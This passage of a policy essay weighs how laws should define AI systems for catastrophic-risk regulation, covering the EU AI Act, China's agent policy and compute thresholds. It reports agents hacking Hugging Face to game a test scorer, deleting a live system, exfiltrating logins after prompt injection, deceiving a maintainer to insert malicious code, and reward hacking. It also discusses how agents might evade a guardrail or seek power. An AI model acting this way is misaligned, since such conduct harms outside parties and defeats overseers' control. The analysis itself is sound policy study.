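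Content duties fit better when an agent writes to people. In February 2026, an agent using OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent tool, published an article attacking a volunteer who had turned down its contribution to a software project. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) lists this among several recent incidents. A label would have told readers that a machine wrote the article, though the attack might still have hurt the volunteer's reputation. The EU's rule that interactive systems must disclose that they are AI would help anyone who gets an email from an agent.

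Two other reported incidents didn't depend on anyone reading what the agent wrote. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system, which led to a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. In the other case, an attacker hid instructions in a web page, and an agent visiting the page for a user followed them and sent the user's login details to an outside server. The weakness there was in how the agent treated text it read, and rules about the text it writes don't address that.

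### The EU's approach and its critics

The EU has not made agents a separate category. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's existing definitions are enough, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface that makes the whole an AI system. Several parts of the Act can therefore apply to an agent. The ban on harmful manipulation applies, as do the high-risk rules if the agent has a listed use, and Article 50 if it interacts with people or generates content. *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, and that the transparency rules for generative AI also apply to them.

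Some of these rules do depend on what agents can do. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and tool use can decide whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, even if its training compute is below the threshold at which the Act presumes such risk. Providers of models with this status must take autonomous capabilities and use in agents into account when managing risks.

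The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems also cover agents that work together. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats systems that jointly influence a decision about a person as a single system, and this extends to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If an employer used one agent to collect applications, another to summarize them and a third to send out interview invitations, the supplier would still be subject to the rules for hiring systems. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't change this, since the draft treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems.

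The bookkeeping agent, however, would probably not be high-risk, because paying a company's bills isn't one of the listed uses. Its supplier would then have no duty to design it for human oversight, and the main remaining duties would concern transparency.

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that even for high-risk agents, the Act applies in principle but falls short in practice. The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but stopping an agent after it has placed an order doesn't cancel the order. The Act also requires accuracy, which depends on there being a right answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so testers may disagree about which allocation was correct. The Act's cybersecurity duties for suppliers of high-risk systems list familiar attacks, such as tampering with training data, but not instructions hidden in a web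 page.

These objections are about how well the rules suit agents, not whether the rules cover them. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask for technical standards that address agents and for more guidance from the AI Office, and neither change would require a new definition. The duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so there is still time to include agents in the standards.

Hacker and Holweg also think agents should count as AI systems, but with duties of their own. They want regulators to pay more attention to the software that divides work among several agents, because new risks can arise from how the agents interact. For contracts, they propose a "traffic light" scheme that grades tasks by risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Under such a scheme, a regular electricity bill might go through automatically, while a large payment to a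 new recipient would need a person's approval. The European Commission calls its own position preliminary and has asked for bids to help it evaluate the safety of agents.

### China's policy on agents

China has gone further than the EU in describing agents as something distinct. On 8 May 2026, its internet regulator and two other government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on agents. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the document defines agents as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". This definition doesn't require generating content, so a warehouse robot that produces no text could qualify. The document also discusses robots for cleaning, warehousing and disaster rescue.

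In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributes privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control to agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions. The regulator's explanation of these risks therefore doesn't rely on content either.

The Opinions respond by dividing decisions into three levels, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*:

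- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorization;
- decisions that the agent may make by itself.

Users keep the right to know what the agent decides and to have the final say. A company could apply this to its bookkeeping agent by letting only people open new accounts, requiring authorization for payments and letting the agent file receipts by itself. The Opinions don't specify which decisions belong at which level, so for now a company would have to decide that itself.

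The Opinions also call for treating sectors differently. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and recalls. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mainly on companies' own assessments and on industry rules. A bookkeeping agent does office work but also moves money, so it is unclear which treatment it would get.

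Accounts differ on how much legal force the Opinions have. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls them a policy document and finds that China has no dedicated rules for agents yet, only requirements scattered among its rules on recommendation, deep synthesis and generative services. Meng's *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives* says the Opinions give companies "clear boundaries and enforcement bases". An alert from the law firm Reed Smith, *Hong Kong's new Guidance on protecting personal data privacy in agentic AI*, describes the mainland's framework for agents as prescriptive, backed by several enforcement agencies, and moving toward mandatory filing.

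The text mostly supports the first view. It contains no fines or compliance deadline for companies, and much of it consists of instructions for the authorities to study, explore or improve something. Filing and recalls are to follow existing laws and standards, so a regulator would need another legal basis to impose them. The other two accounts may be partly right, since officials could use the Opinions to interpret binding rules, and Reed Smith describes a framework that includes laws with penalties.

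The follow-up has been mostly voluntary too. In November 2026, a state research institute and companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent launched a "self-discipline" convention on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Some of its eight measures, such as speeding up the use of agents in manufacturing, promote the industry instead of restraining it.

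Meng describes the Opinions as part of a shift from "content governance" to "behavioural governance". That shift has happened more in policy than in law. A Chinese company that sells an agent to the public still has binding duties for the text the agent generates, but the three levels of decision remain guidance. Zhao notes that the 2023 Measures offered only limited guidance on autonomous agents. Premise 4 fails here on the government's own account, because it would hardly have needed a separate policy on permissions if the rules on content had been enough.

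### What agents did during tests in 2026

Two serious incidents in July 2026 happened while organizations were testing agents' hacking skills. In the first, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' records for METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI had meant to keep its tens of thousands of agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these took part in the attack.

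The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. Some joined the attack even though they recognized in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI for their investigation, and the records were so long that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small share of the activity. The figures don't show that such behavior is common, since even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000, no more than about 6 percent of the agents joined the communication.

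The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this was generated text, but a label telling people a machine had written it would have changed nothing, because the text was meant for other agents. The harm came from what the agents did to another company's systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered the second incident on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35.

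These figures don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and errors in some instructions made the permitted solution look impossible. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. But the problem doesn't seem to be confined to those models, since AISI reported in September that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

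Generated content did matter in the most serious AISI case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would prohibit this deception. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so its developer couldn't comply just by labeling the product and would have to control how the agent behaves. The attempt failed because a person reviewed the code and refused it.

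### Cars and games

A system can also act without generating content for anyone. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and so failed to predict her path. Uber disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if necessary, was looking at a phone.

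The software applied the wrong label, which mattered because it also controlled the car. If it had only displayed warnings, an attentive driver would probably have seen her and braked. Some newer driving systems sample possible routes from a learned distribution, which makes them generative in the statistical sense, but they still transport passengers rather than produce content for them.

Supporters of a generative category can point out that driverless cars have their own road and vehicle safety laws. Those laws fit the problem because they deal with brakes, crash reports and recalls, but software agents mostly have no equivalent. For example, no regulator has to approve a bookkeeping agent before it gets access to a bank account.

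Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that an opinion from China's highest court makes providers of software-based generative AI liable only if they were at fault, but sets a stricter standard for AI in a physical body, such as a robot. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous the AI is, the higher the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users.

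Game-playing agents are highly autonomous and almost always harmless. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the agent drove in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, crashing into other boats and catching fire. Its score was on average about 20 percent higher than that of human players. Like the agents at OpenAI ten years later, it pursued the score instead of the purpose of the task. It produced no text, and its mistakes affected nothing outside the game.

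### Autonomy, permissions or generation?

Comparing these systems helps to separate the possible explanations.

| System | Generates content for a person | Acts without approval | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping assistant that drafts payments | Yes | No | Nothing by itself |
| Bookkeeping agent that makes payments | No, only an instruction for software | Yes | The company's bank balance |
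| Driverless car | No | Yes | The movement of a car |
| Agent playing a boat-racing game | No | Yes | A simulated race |

Whether a system is generative doesn't explain the pattern, since the one that writes something for a person to read is the safest of the first three. Autonomy explains part of it. The car and the game-playing agent both act without approval, but only the car can kill someone, because only the car controls anything dangerous. An agent's mistakes can therefore do much damage only if it has both autonomy and permission to do consequential things.

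The company in the payment example could replace its language model with an ordinary classifier that reads the digits on each invoice. If the classifier also added an extra zero to the amount on five invoices a month, and the software paid them automatically, the loss would still be €21,600. In the formula, the type of model affects the number of wrong instructions, but whether anyone stops them and how much each one costs depend on the company's setup.

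Language models still add risks in practice. A digit reader can do only one job, so nobody would give it access to email, files and a bank account. A language model can use all of them, and people give it wider permissions because that makes it more useful. It can also follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document, which a digit reader can't. But these risks come from the model's generality and from how it handles what it reads. The song generator that the EU considers too narrow to be general-purpose is also generative, but it has neither problem.

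Permissions are also an imperfect explanation, because capable agents don't always stay within them. AISI chose to give its agents internet access and can now restrict it, but OpenAI's agents found a way to contact each other even though OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. An official who checked only the OpenAI agents' permissions would have expected thousands of separate tests, not a coordinated attack by about 700 agents.

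## Which systems could cause a catastrophe

Premise 5 claims that whether a system is generative is a good indicator of whether it could cause a catastrophe, and that no other trigger for regulation is a better one. The first claim is true only if dangerous systems are much more common among generative systems than among others, and few dangerous systems are non-generative.

Suppose a country has 10,000 generative products, 50 of which could cause a catastrophe, and 90,000 other AI products, 5 of which could. A generative product is then 90 times as likely to be capable of causing one, and a law on generative AI would cover 50 of the 55 products that could. Generation would be a useful proxy for this risk, but the law would also cover 199 products that could not cause a catastrophe for every one that could, and the worst catastrophe could still come from one of the 5 products it missed. No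 one has real figures for these numbers. The evidence comes from tests of what systems can do, a few near misses, and arguments about what could go wrong.

### Why general models cause the most concern

The AI systems that cause the gravest concern today are mostly language models and the agents built on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. The severe risks it discusses include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It covers only general-purpose AI, so its choice of examples can't show that other systems are safe, but the evidence about language models is substantial.

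General models can explain laboratory procedures and help find out why an experiment failed. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model, which produces only text, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic had already concluded that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

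A newer model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from exercises in which people worked with the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was. The model saved time, but on plans that probably won't work, so it is still a long way from replacing an expert.

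Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the threshold for new weapons, but isn't convinced that such exercises would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand. In a review of the earlier judgment on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run more exercises with people and commission independent risk assessments.

The findings on hacking are less tentative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also rates a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

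Some people try to misuse these models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the biological cases were five examples of research that could have helped with weapons, and Anthropic banned accounts in response. Such research can also have peaceful purposes, so the cases don't prove that five groups were trying to build weapons.

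Bengio and colleagues found that AI had mainly made existing cyberattack methods faster or easier to use on a large scale. They reviewed evidence published before December 2025, so their finding doesn't reflect models like Astra.

### A trial with 153 novices

Tests of what a model knows may exaggerate how much it helps someone in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this help among 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the procedures.

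Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) | 4 of 77 (5.2 percent) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 55.3 percent | 68.8 percent |

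Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants with language models did get further on average, and more of them than of the other participants completed each step, for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a wide 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

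The main result is good evidence against the idea that any novice with a mid-2025 chatbot could do this work, but weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, a range that includes a doubling. The trial also can't show how much today's models help, or how much any model helps a trained biologist. An earlier study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that models helped substantially with tasks standing in for acquiring a biological weapon.

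The trial is especially relevant to premise 5 because the control group could use Google and YouTube, which rank existing material. It therefore measured what generated answers added to ranked ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got genetic sequences and materials wrong. So generated answers helped only when the model was capable enough to get them right.

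### Does generation cause the danger?

Comparing three systems helps separate the knowledge a model contains from the form of its output. The first is a small image generator, the second is a frontier language model, and the third is the same frontier model behind software that restricts its answers to "yes" or "no".

| System | Produces content | Broad knowledge | A possible contribution to catastrophe |
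|---|---|---|---|
| Small image generator | Yes | No | Deceiving someone who controls something dangerous |
| Frontier language model | Yes | Yes | Advising on weapons or attacking computers |
| The same model, limited to yes or no | No | Yes | Confirming which of an expert's ideas would work |

The image generator could contribute to a catastrophe only if someone believed a picture and then did something disastrous. A person could fake such a picture without AI. The generator can't provide instructions for making a weapon or find a flaw in a bank's software.

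Limiting the frontier model to yes-or-no answers makes it safer mainly when the user is a novice, who may not know what to ask. An expert may need only a few answers. Suppose a scientist has 20 ideas, only one of which would work, and testing each takes a month. Testing them one at a time in random order, the scientist would need 10.5 months on average to find the right one. A model that answered "Would this work?" correctly every time would leave only one idea to test. No current model is that reliable, but even a moderately accurate one could save months.

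The restriction may also fail to stop the model from giving detailed instructions, because a program could assemble text from its answers, as with the commercial decision models. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of remaining possibilities, so 17 answers are enough to pick one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 (2^17 is 131,072), and 5,100 would in principle be enough for a 300-word reply.

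Developers also treat knowledge as the main issue in their own tests. Anthropic's automated tests for the higher biological threshold include one on designing RNA sequences and one on predicting how well altered virus shells work. The first requires the model to produce something new, but an ordinary predictive model could do the second.

Generation is still linked to danger. Language models acquired much of their broad knowledge by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Writing also lets them produce computer code and instructions for tools, which makes them useful as agents. A legislator looking for dangerous models in 2026 would therefore find many more among text generators than among AI systems chosen at random. But the legislator would find almost none among small image or song generators, because training a model to generate gives it broad knowledge only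 if the data and the model are suitable.

### Biological tools that predict and design

Some biological tools are harder to classify as generative or discriminative. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape affects what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, calculates a likely shape from the chain's sequence. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step, much as an image generator does. Running it several times can produce different shapes for the same protein.

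AlphaFold 3 is therefore generative in the statistical sense, while AlphaFold 2 is closer to a discriminative model. Both are predictors, and a biologist might use either to answer the same question about a protein. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This wider range matters more for medicine and misuse than the model's use of diffusion. The two changes are related, though, because diffusion made it easier to handle many types of molecule with one method.

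Diffusion also introduced a new fault in AlphaFold 3, which sometimes gives a neat structure to part of a protein that has no fixed shape. DeepMind reduced this problem by including predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 in the training data. An official concerned with reliability would have good reason to ask about the fault, but it has little to do with whether either tool could contribute to a catastrophe.

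Other tools propose new biological material instead of predicting the properties of existing material. Researchers have used one such model to design a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the first time generative AI has designed a whole genome. They also report that some models can design pathogens more harmful than the natural versions. Here generation contributes directly to the danger, because someone might misuse the design itself.

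Many AI-generated proteins don't work, so a design tool, like other generators, is more useful with a predictor that screens out the failures. In one early demonstration, researchers made minor changes to a tool intended to design less toxic molecules and used it to design more toxic ones. Its ability to predict toxicity was useful for both purposes.

Bengio and colleagues define biological and chemical AI tools as ones that identify, categorize or design biological or chemical material, so their category includes both classifiers and generators. One study they cite found that 23 percent of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3 percent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. Some developers take precautions, such as excluding pathogen data from training or giving access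 only to selected researchers.

Definitions of general-purpose AI treat biological models inconsistently. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because scientists can adapt it to many tasks within biology. They also include Evo 2, which learned from DNA sequences and can write new ones. Evo 2 exceeds the training compute threshold in the European Commission's test for general-purpose models, but it probably fails the test because DNA is neither human language nor a picture. A law that defined generative AI as producing "text, images, audio or video" might exclude Evo 2 for the same reason, even though the model is plainly generative.

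Language models are making specialized tools easier to use. An agent can now operate a biological tool for someone who describes the task in ordinary words. If most novices used the tools this way, a law on generative AI that required safeguards in agents could reduce the risk from predictors it doesn't cover directly. It would do less about experts, who can use the tools without an agent. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear how much connecting language models to these tools increases the overall risk, especially with novice users.

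### False alarms and wrong targets

A classifier can also contribute to a catastrophe if people or weapons act on its output. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not detected any. Investigators later concluded that the system had misclassified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

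The system predated modern machine learning, but like a classifier, it assigned a label, "launch", to what its sensors detected. No one knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack, since other officers might also have doubted the alarm. Still, the wrong label brought two nuclear powers closer to war without any system generating content.

Bayes' rule shows why such alarms need careful checking. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. If an attack happens on one day in 100,000, the probability that an alarm is real is:

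(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, although the system looks very accurate. A government that connected the system directly to its missiles would almost certainly start a war by mistake before it answered a real attack. A second kind of sensor, such as the radar that Petrov could consult, makes an alarm much more informative if the two sensors are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

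Target recognition systems can make similar mistakes in combat. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and British investigators found that its criteria for recognizing that kind of missile were too broad.

Two deaths are not a catastrophe on the scale premise 5 concerns, but many weapons may use the same classifier. Suppose it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. Autonomous weapons that examined 100,000 civilian vehicles and attacked every one the classifier labeled military would attack about 100. These errors might be concentrated in one place, for example where farmers drive trucks that look like army vehicles. More accurate recognition would reduce these mistakes, but it could also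 make the weapons more useful for deliberate killing.

Supporters of a generative category can reply that civilian AI laws usually leave military systems to other rules. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, whether or not they generate content. SB 53 wouldn't cover an accidental nuclear war caused by a simple warning system, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires a frontier model to contribute. Military classifiers are still a good argument against the claim that only systems that generate content can cause a catastrophe, even if they are a poor argument for regulating missile warnings under an ordinary AI statute.

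### A proposal for AI that explains without acting

In loss-of-control scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think it could lead to human extinction, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that people will detect dangerous behavior in time. Bengio and colleagues explain that a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and the access and opportunity. None of these conditions requires the system to produce content for people.

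In the same report, published in February 2026, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The July incidents involving agents came later, but they fell well short of an irreversible loss of control.

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that report, is also the lead author of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to reduce the danger. The paper argues that the main problem is agency, meaning the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. People can't specify exactly what they want, so a capable agent may find a harmful way to satisfy its instructions. Staying switched on and gaining power would also help an agent achieve many different goals, so it has a reason to seek both. An agent that learned to seek reward might try to take control of the process that supplies it, and then try to stop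 people from taking control back.

They propose building a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world instead of changing it. One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. Another answers questions by considering those theories and giving a probability. In simplified form:

p(answer | question, data) = Σ p(theory | data) × p(answer | question, theory)

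The sum covers all the theories under consideration, so an answer can reflect several explanations instead of relying on the most likely one.

Suppose an agent wants to change some settings at a power station, and the question is whether this would cause a dangerous failure. The Scientist AI has three theories about how the station works:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of failure if the theory is right | Contribution to the total |
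|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The total risk is 3.27 percent. If the station's owner accepts no more than a 1 percent risk, the system blocks the change. If the system had used only theory A, the most likely one, it would have calculated a risk of 0.1 percent and allowed the change.

The proposal includes several ways to keep the system from becoming an agent. Its training objective would not depend on how its answers affect the real world, so training would not reward it for influencing events. It could also make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, which would help when publishing a forecast might change the result, as in an election. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become more accurate and safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution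 that a larger system can approach more closely. The proposal is a research plan, so these advantages still need testing in a system as capable as the agents it is meant to replace or control.

A Scientist AI would probably count as generative because it would generate theories and, when asked, explain its answers in words. A robot that used V-JEPA 2 to choose its movements would be an agent but would generate no content. If Bengio and colleagues are right about where the danger comes from, a law on generative AI would cover the safer design and could miss a much more capable successor to the robot.

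### How a predictor can become an agent

The obvious objection is that someone could build an agent around a Scientist AI. A short program could list possible actions, ask how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carry out the one with the highest probability:

chosen action = the action a with the highest p(goal achieved | a)

The program needs no knowledge of the world because the predictor supplies it. If the program repeats the process after each action, it can pursue a long plan. V-JEPA 2's planner already works in roughly this way, using a model that only predicts. So even if the predictor has no goals of its own, a customer can still supply one.

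Bengio and colleagues expect agents to remain in use, and want their system to act as a guardrail that calculates the probability of harm from each proposed action and blocks those that are too risky. They also suggest other limits on agents, such as restricting what they know, which actions they can take, or how far ahead they can plan. These measures help only if the people who deploy agents adopt them. A criminal with a copy of a Scientist AI could connect it to an agent and leave out the guardrail.

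Focusing on agency also does less to address weapons advice, because someone who asks how to make a weapon already has the goal and can take the actions. An honest, accurate predictor might help that person more than a chatbot that makes mistakes. The proposal would allow a separate copy of the Scientist AI to withhold harmful answers, so the system would need safeguards against misuse as well as against agency.

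The guardrail could also fail. It is a classifier that estimates the probability that each proposed action will cause harm, then allows or blocks the action. If it mistakenly approved one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors were independent, an agent that tried 500 versions of a harmful plan would have about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.999^500) of getting at least one through. An agent that learned which plans the guardrail misjudged could succeed more often. Developers would therefore have to test the guardrail against an agent trying to get past it. An official who examined only the agent's generated output would miss the component meant to prevent the catastrophe.

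## Other ways to decide which systems a law covers

The second half of premise 5 is that every alternative to generation would be a worse trigger for a law on catastrophic risk. If that were true, generation would be the right trigger despite its gaps. The main alternatives are a system's use, its generality, the compute used to train it, its results in tests of dangerous abilities, its autonomy and permissions, and the size of its developer.

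### What a legal definition has to do

Schuett, in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law and good legislative practice. A definition should not cover cases that need no regulation or miss cases that do, the two faults of Schauer's restaurant sign. It should also be precise, understandable to people without expert knowledge, easy to apply with the information they usually have, and flexible enough to still work as technology changes.

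Schuett argues that the term "AI" fails the most important of these requirements and that legislators should instead define a law's scope by the sources of the risk: a system's technical approach (how it is made), its application (what people use it for) and its capabilities (what it can do). Schuett rates all three as precise, understandable and practicable, but finds that definitions based on technical approaches or capabilities include some systems that do not need regulating and miss some that do. A rule for every machine that can move physical objects, for example, would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots. Schuett thinks definitions based on applications avoid including too many systems, but can still miss risks that depend on how a system works.

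In these terms, the statistical line between generative and discriminative models sorts systems by technical approach, and the output line sorts them by capability. Schuett would combine several elements. For example, a law might cover facial recognition systems that police use and that were trained with supervised learning (on labeled examples). Each added condition excludes more of the harmless systems, but it also gives developers another way to avoid the law, in this case by changing the training method.

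### Use and generality

A trigger based on use fits harms that depend on the setting, such as a biased hiring decision. It is also practical. Koonin (2026) describes regulation of AI applications as already underway and broadly feasible, whereas governments that try to control frontier development have trouble verifying compliance.

The main objection to listing uses is that the list can cover too many people and still miss the most serious dangers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticize HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that it could have covered a small business that advertised a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also note that the bill exempted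 small businesses that merely use AI, so the example fits a larger employer better. Tighter drafting can also solve much of this problem. Colorado's law, for example, excludes advertising and applies only if a system materially influences the decision.

Rules based on how a system is used have another problem, which better drafting can't solve. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its customers probably can't detect this, and a rule about how they use the model comes too late. Legislators also can't list uses that nobody has thought of yet.

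A law that covers AI systems based on their generality can apply before anyone knows all their uses. One fault in a general model can affect every product that contains it, and the developer is usually best placed to fix it. But generality is hard to measure, and the European Commission had to use compute and output as proxies. Schuett doubts that anyone can define the generality of very advanced AI precisely enough for a law, and suggests naming narrower abilities instead, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly. Generality is also a poor guide to how severe the harm could be, since a narrow tool for designing toxins could be more dangerous than a general model that performs poorly at every task.

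### The case for training compute in 2024

The most influential defense of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), predates the current generation of models. They argued that compute was the best available "initial filter" for finding general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean more risk. None of these links is perfect, so they called compute a very crude proxy and thought it generally shouldn't decide which safety measures a company must take.

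The advantages of a compute threshold were mostly practical. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. The threshold also spares small companies, because 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, which makes optimistic assumptions about chip rental prices. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) made a similar case a year later, noting that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

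Critics doubted that the link between training compute and risk was stable. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Supporters also disagree about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, four of which set a ceiling on training compute. Those ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

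### Compute that the thresholds don't count

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Later stages usually added about 1 percent to that compute, and Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the original compute.

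Part of that gain came from inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 because it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. An earlier version of the essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), includes a rule of thumb that leads to roughly this result:

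effective power of ten = power of ten in training + 0.7 × extra powers of ten in inference

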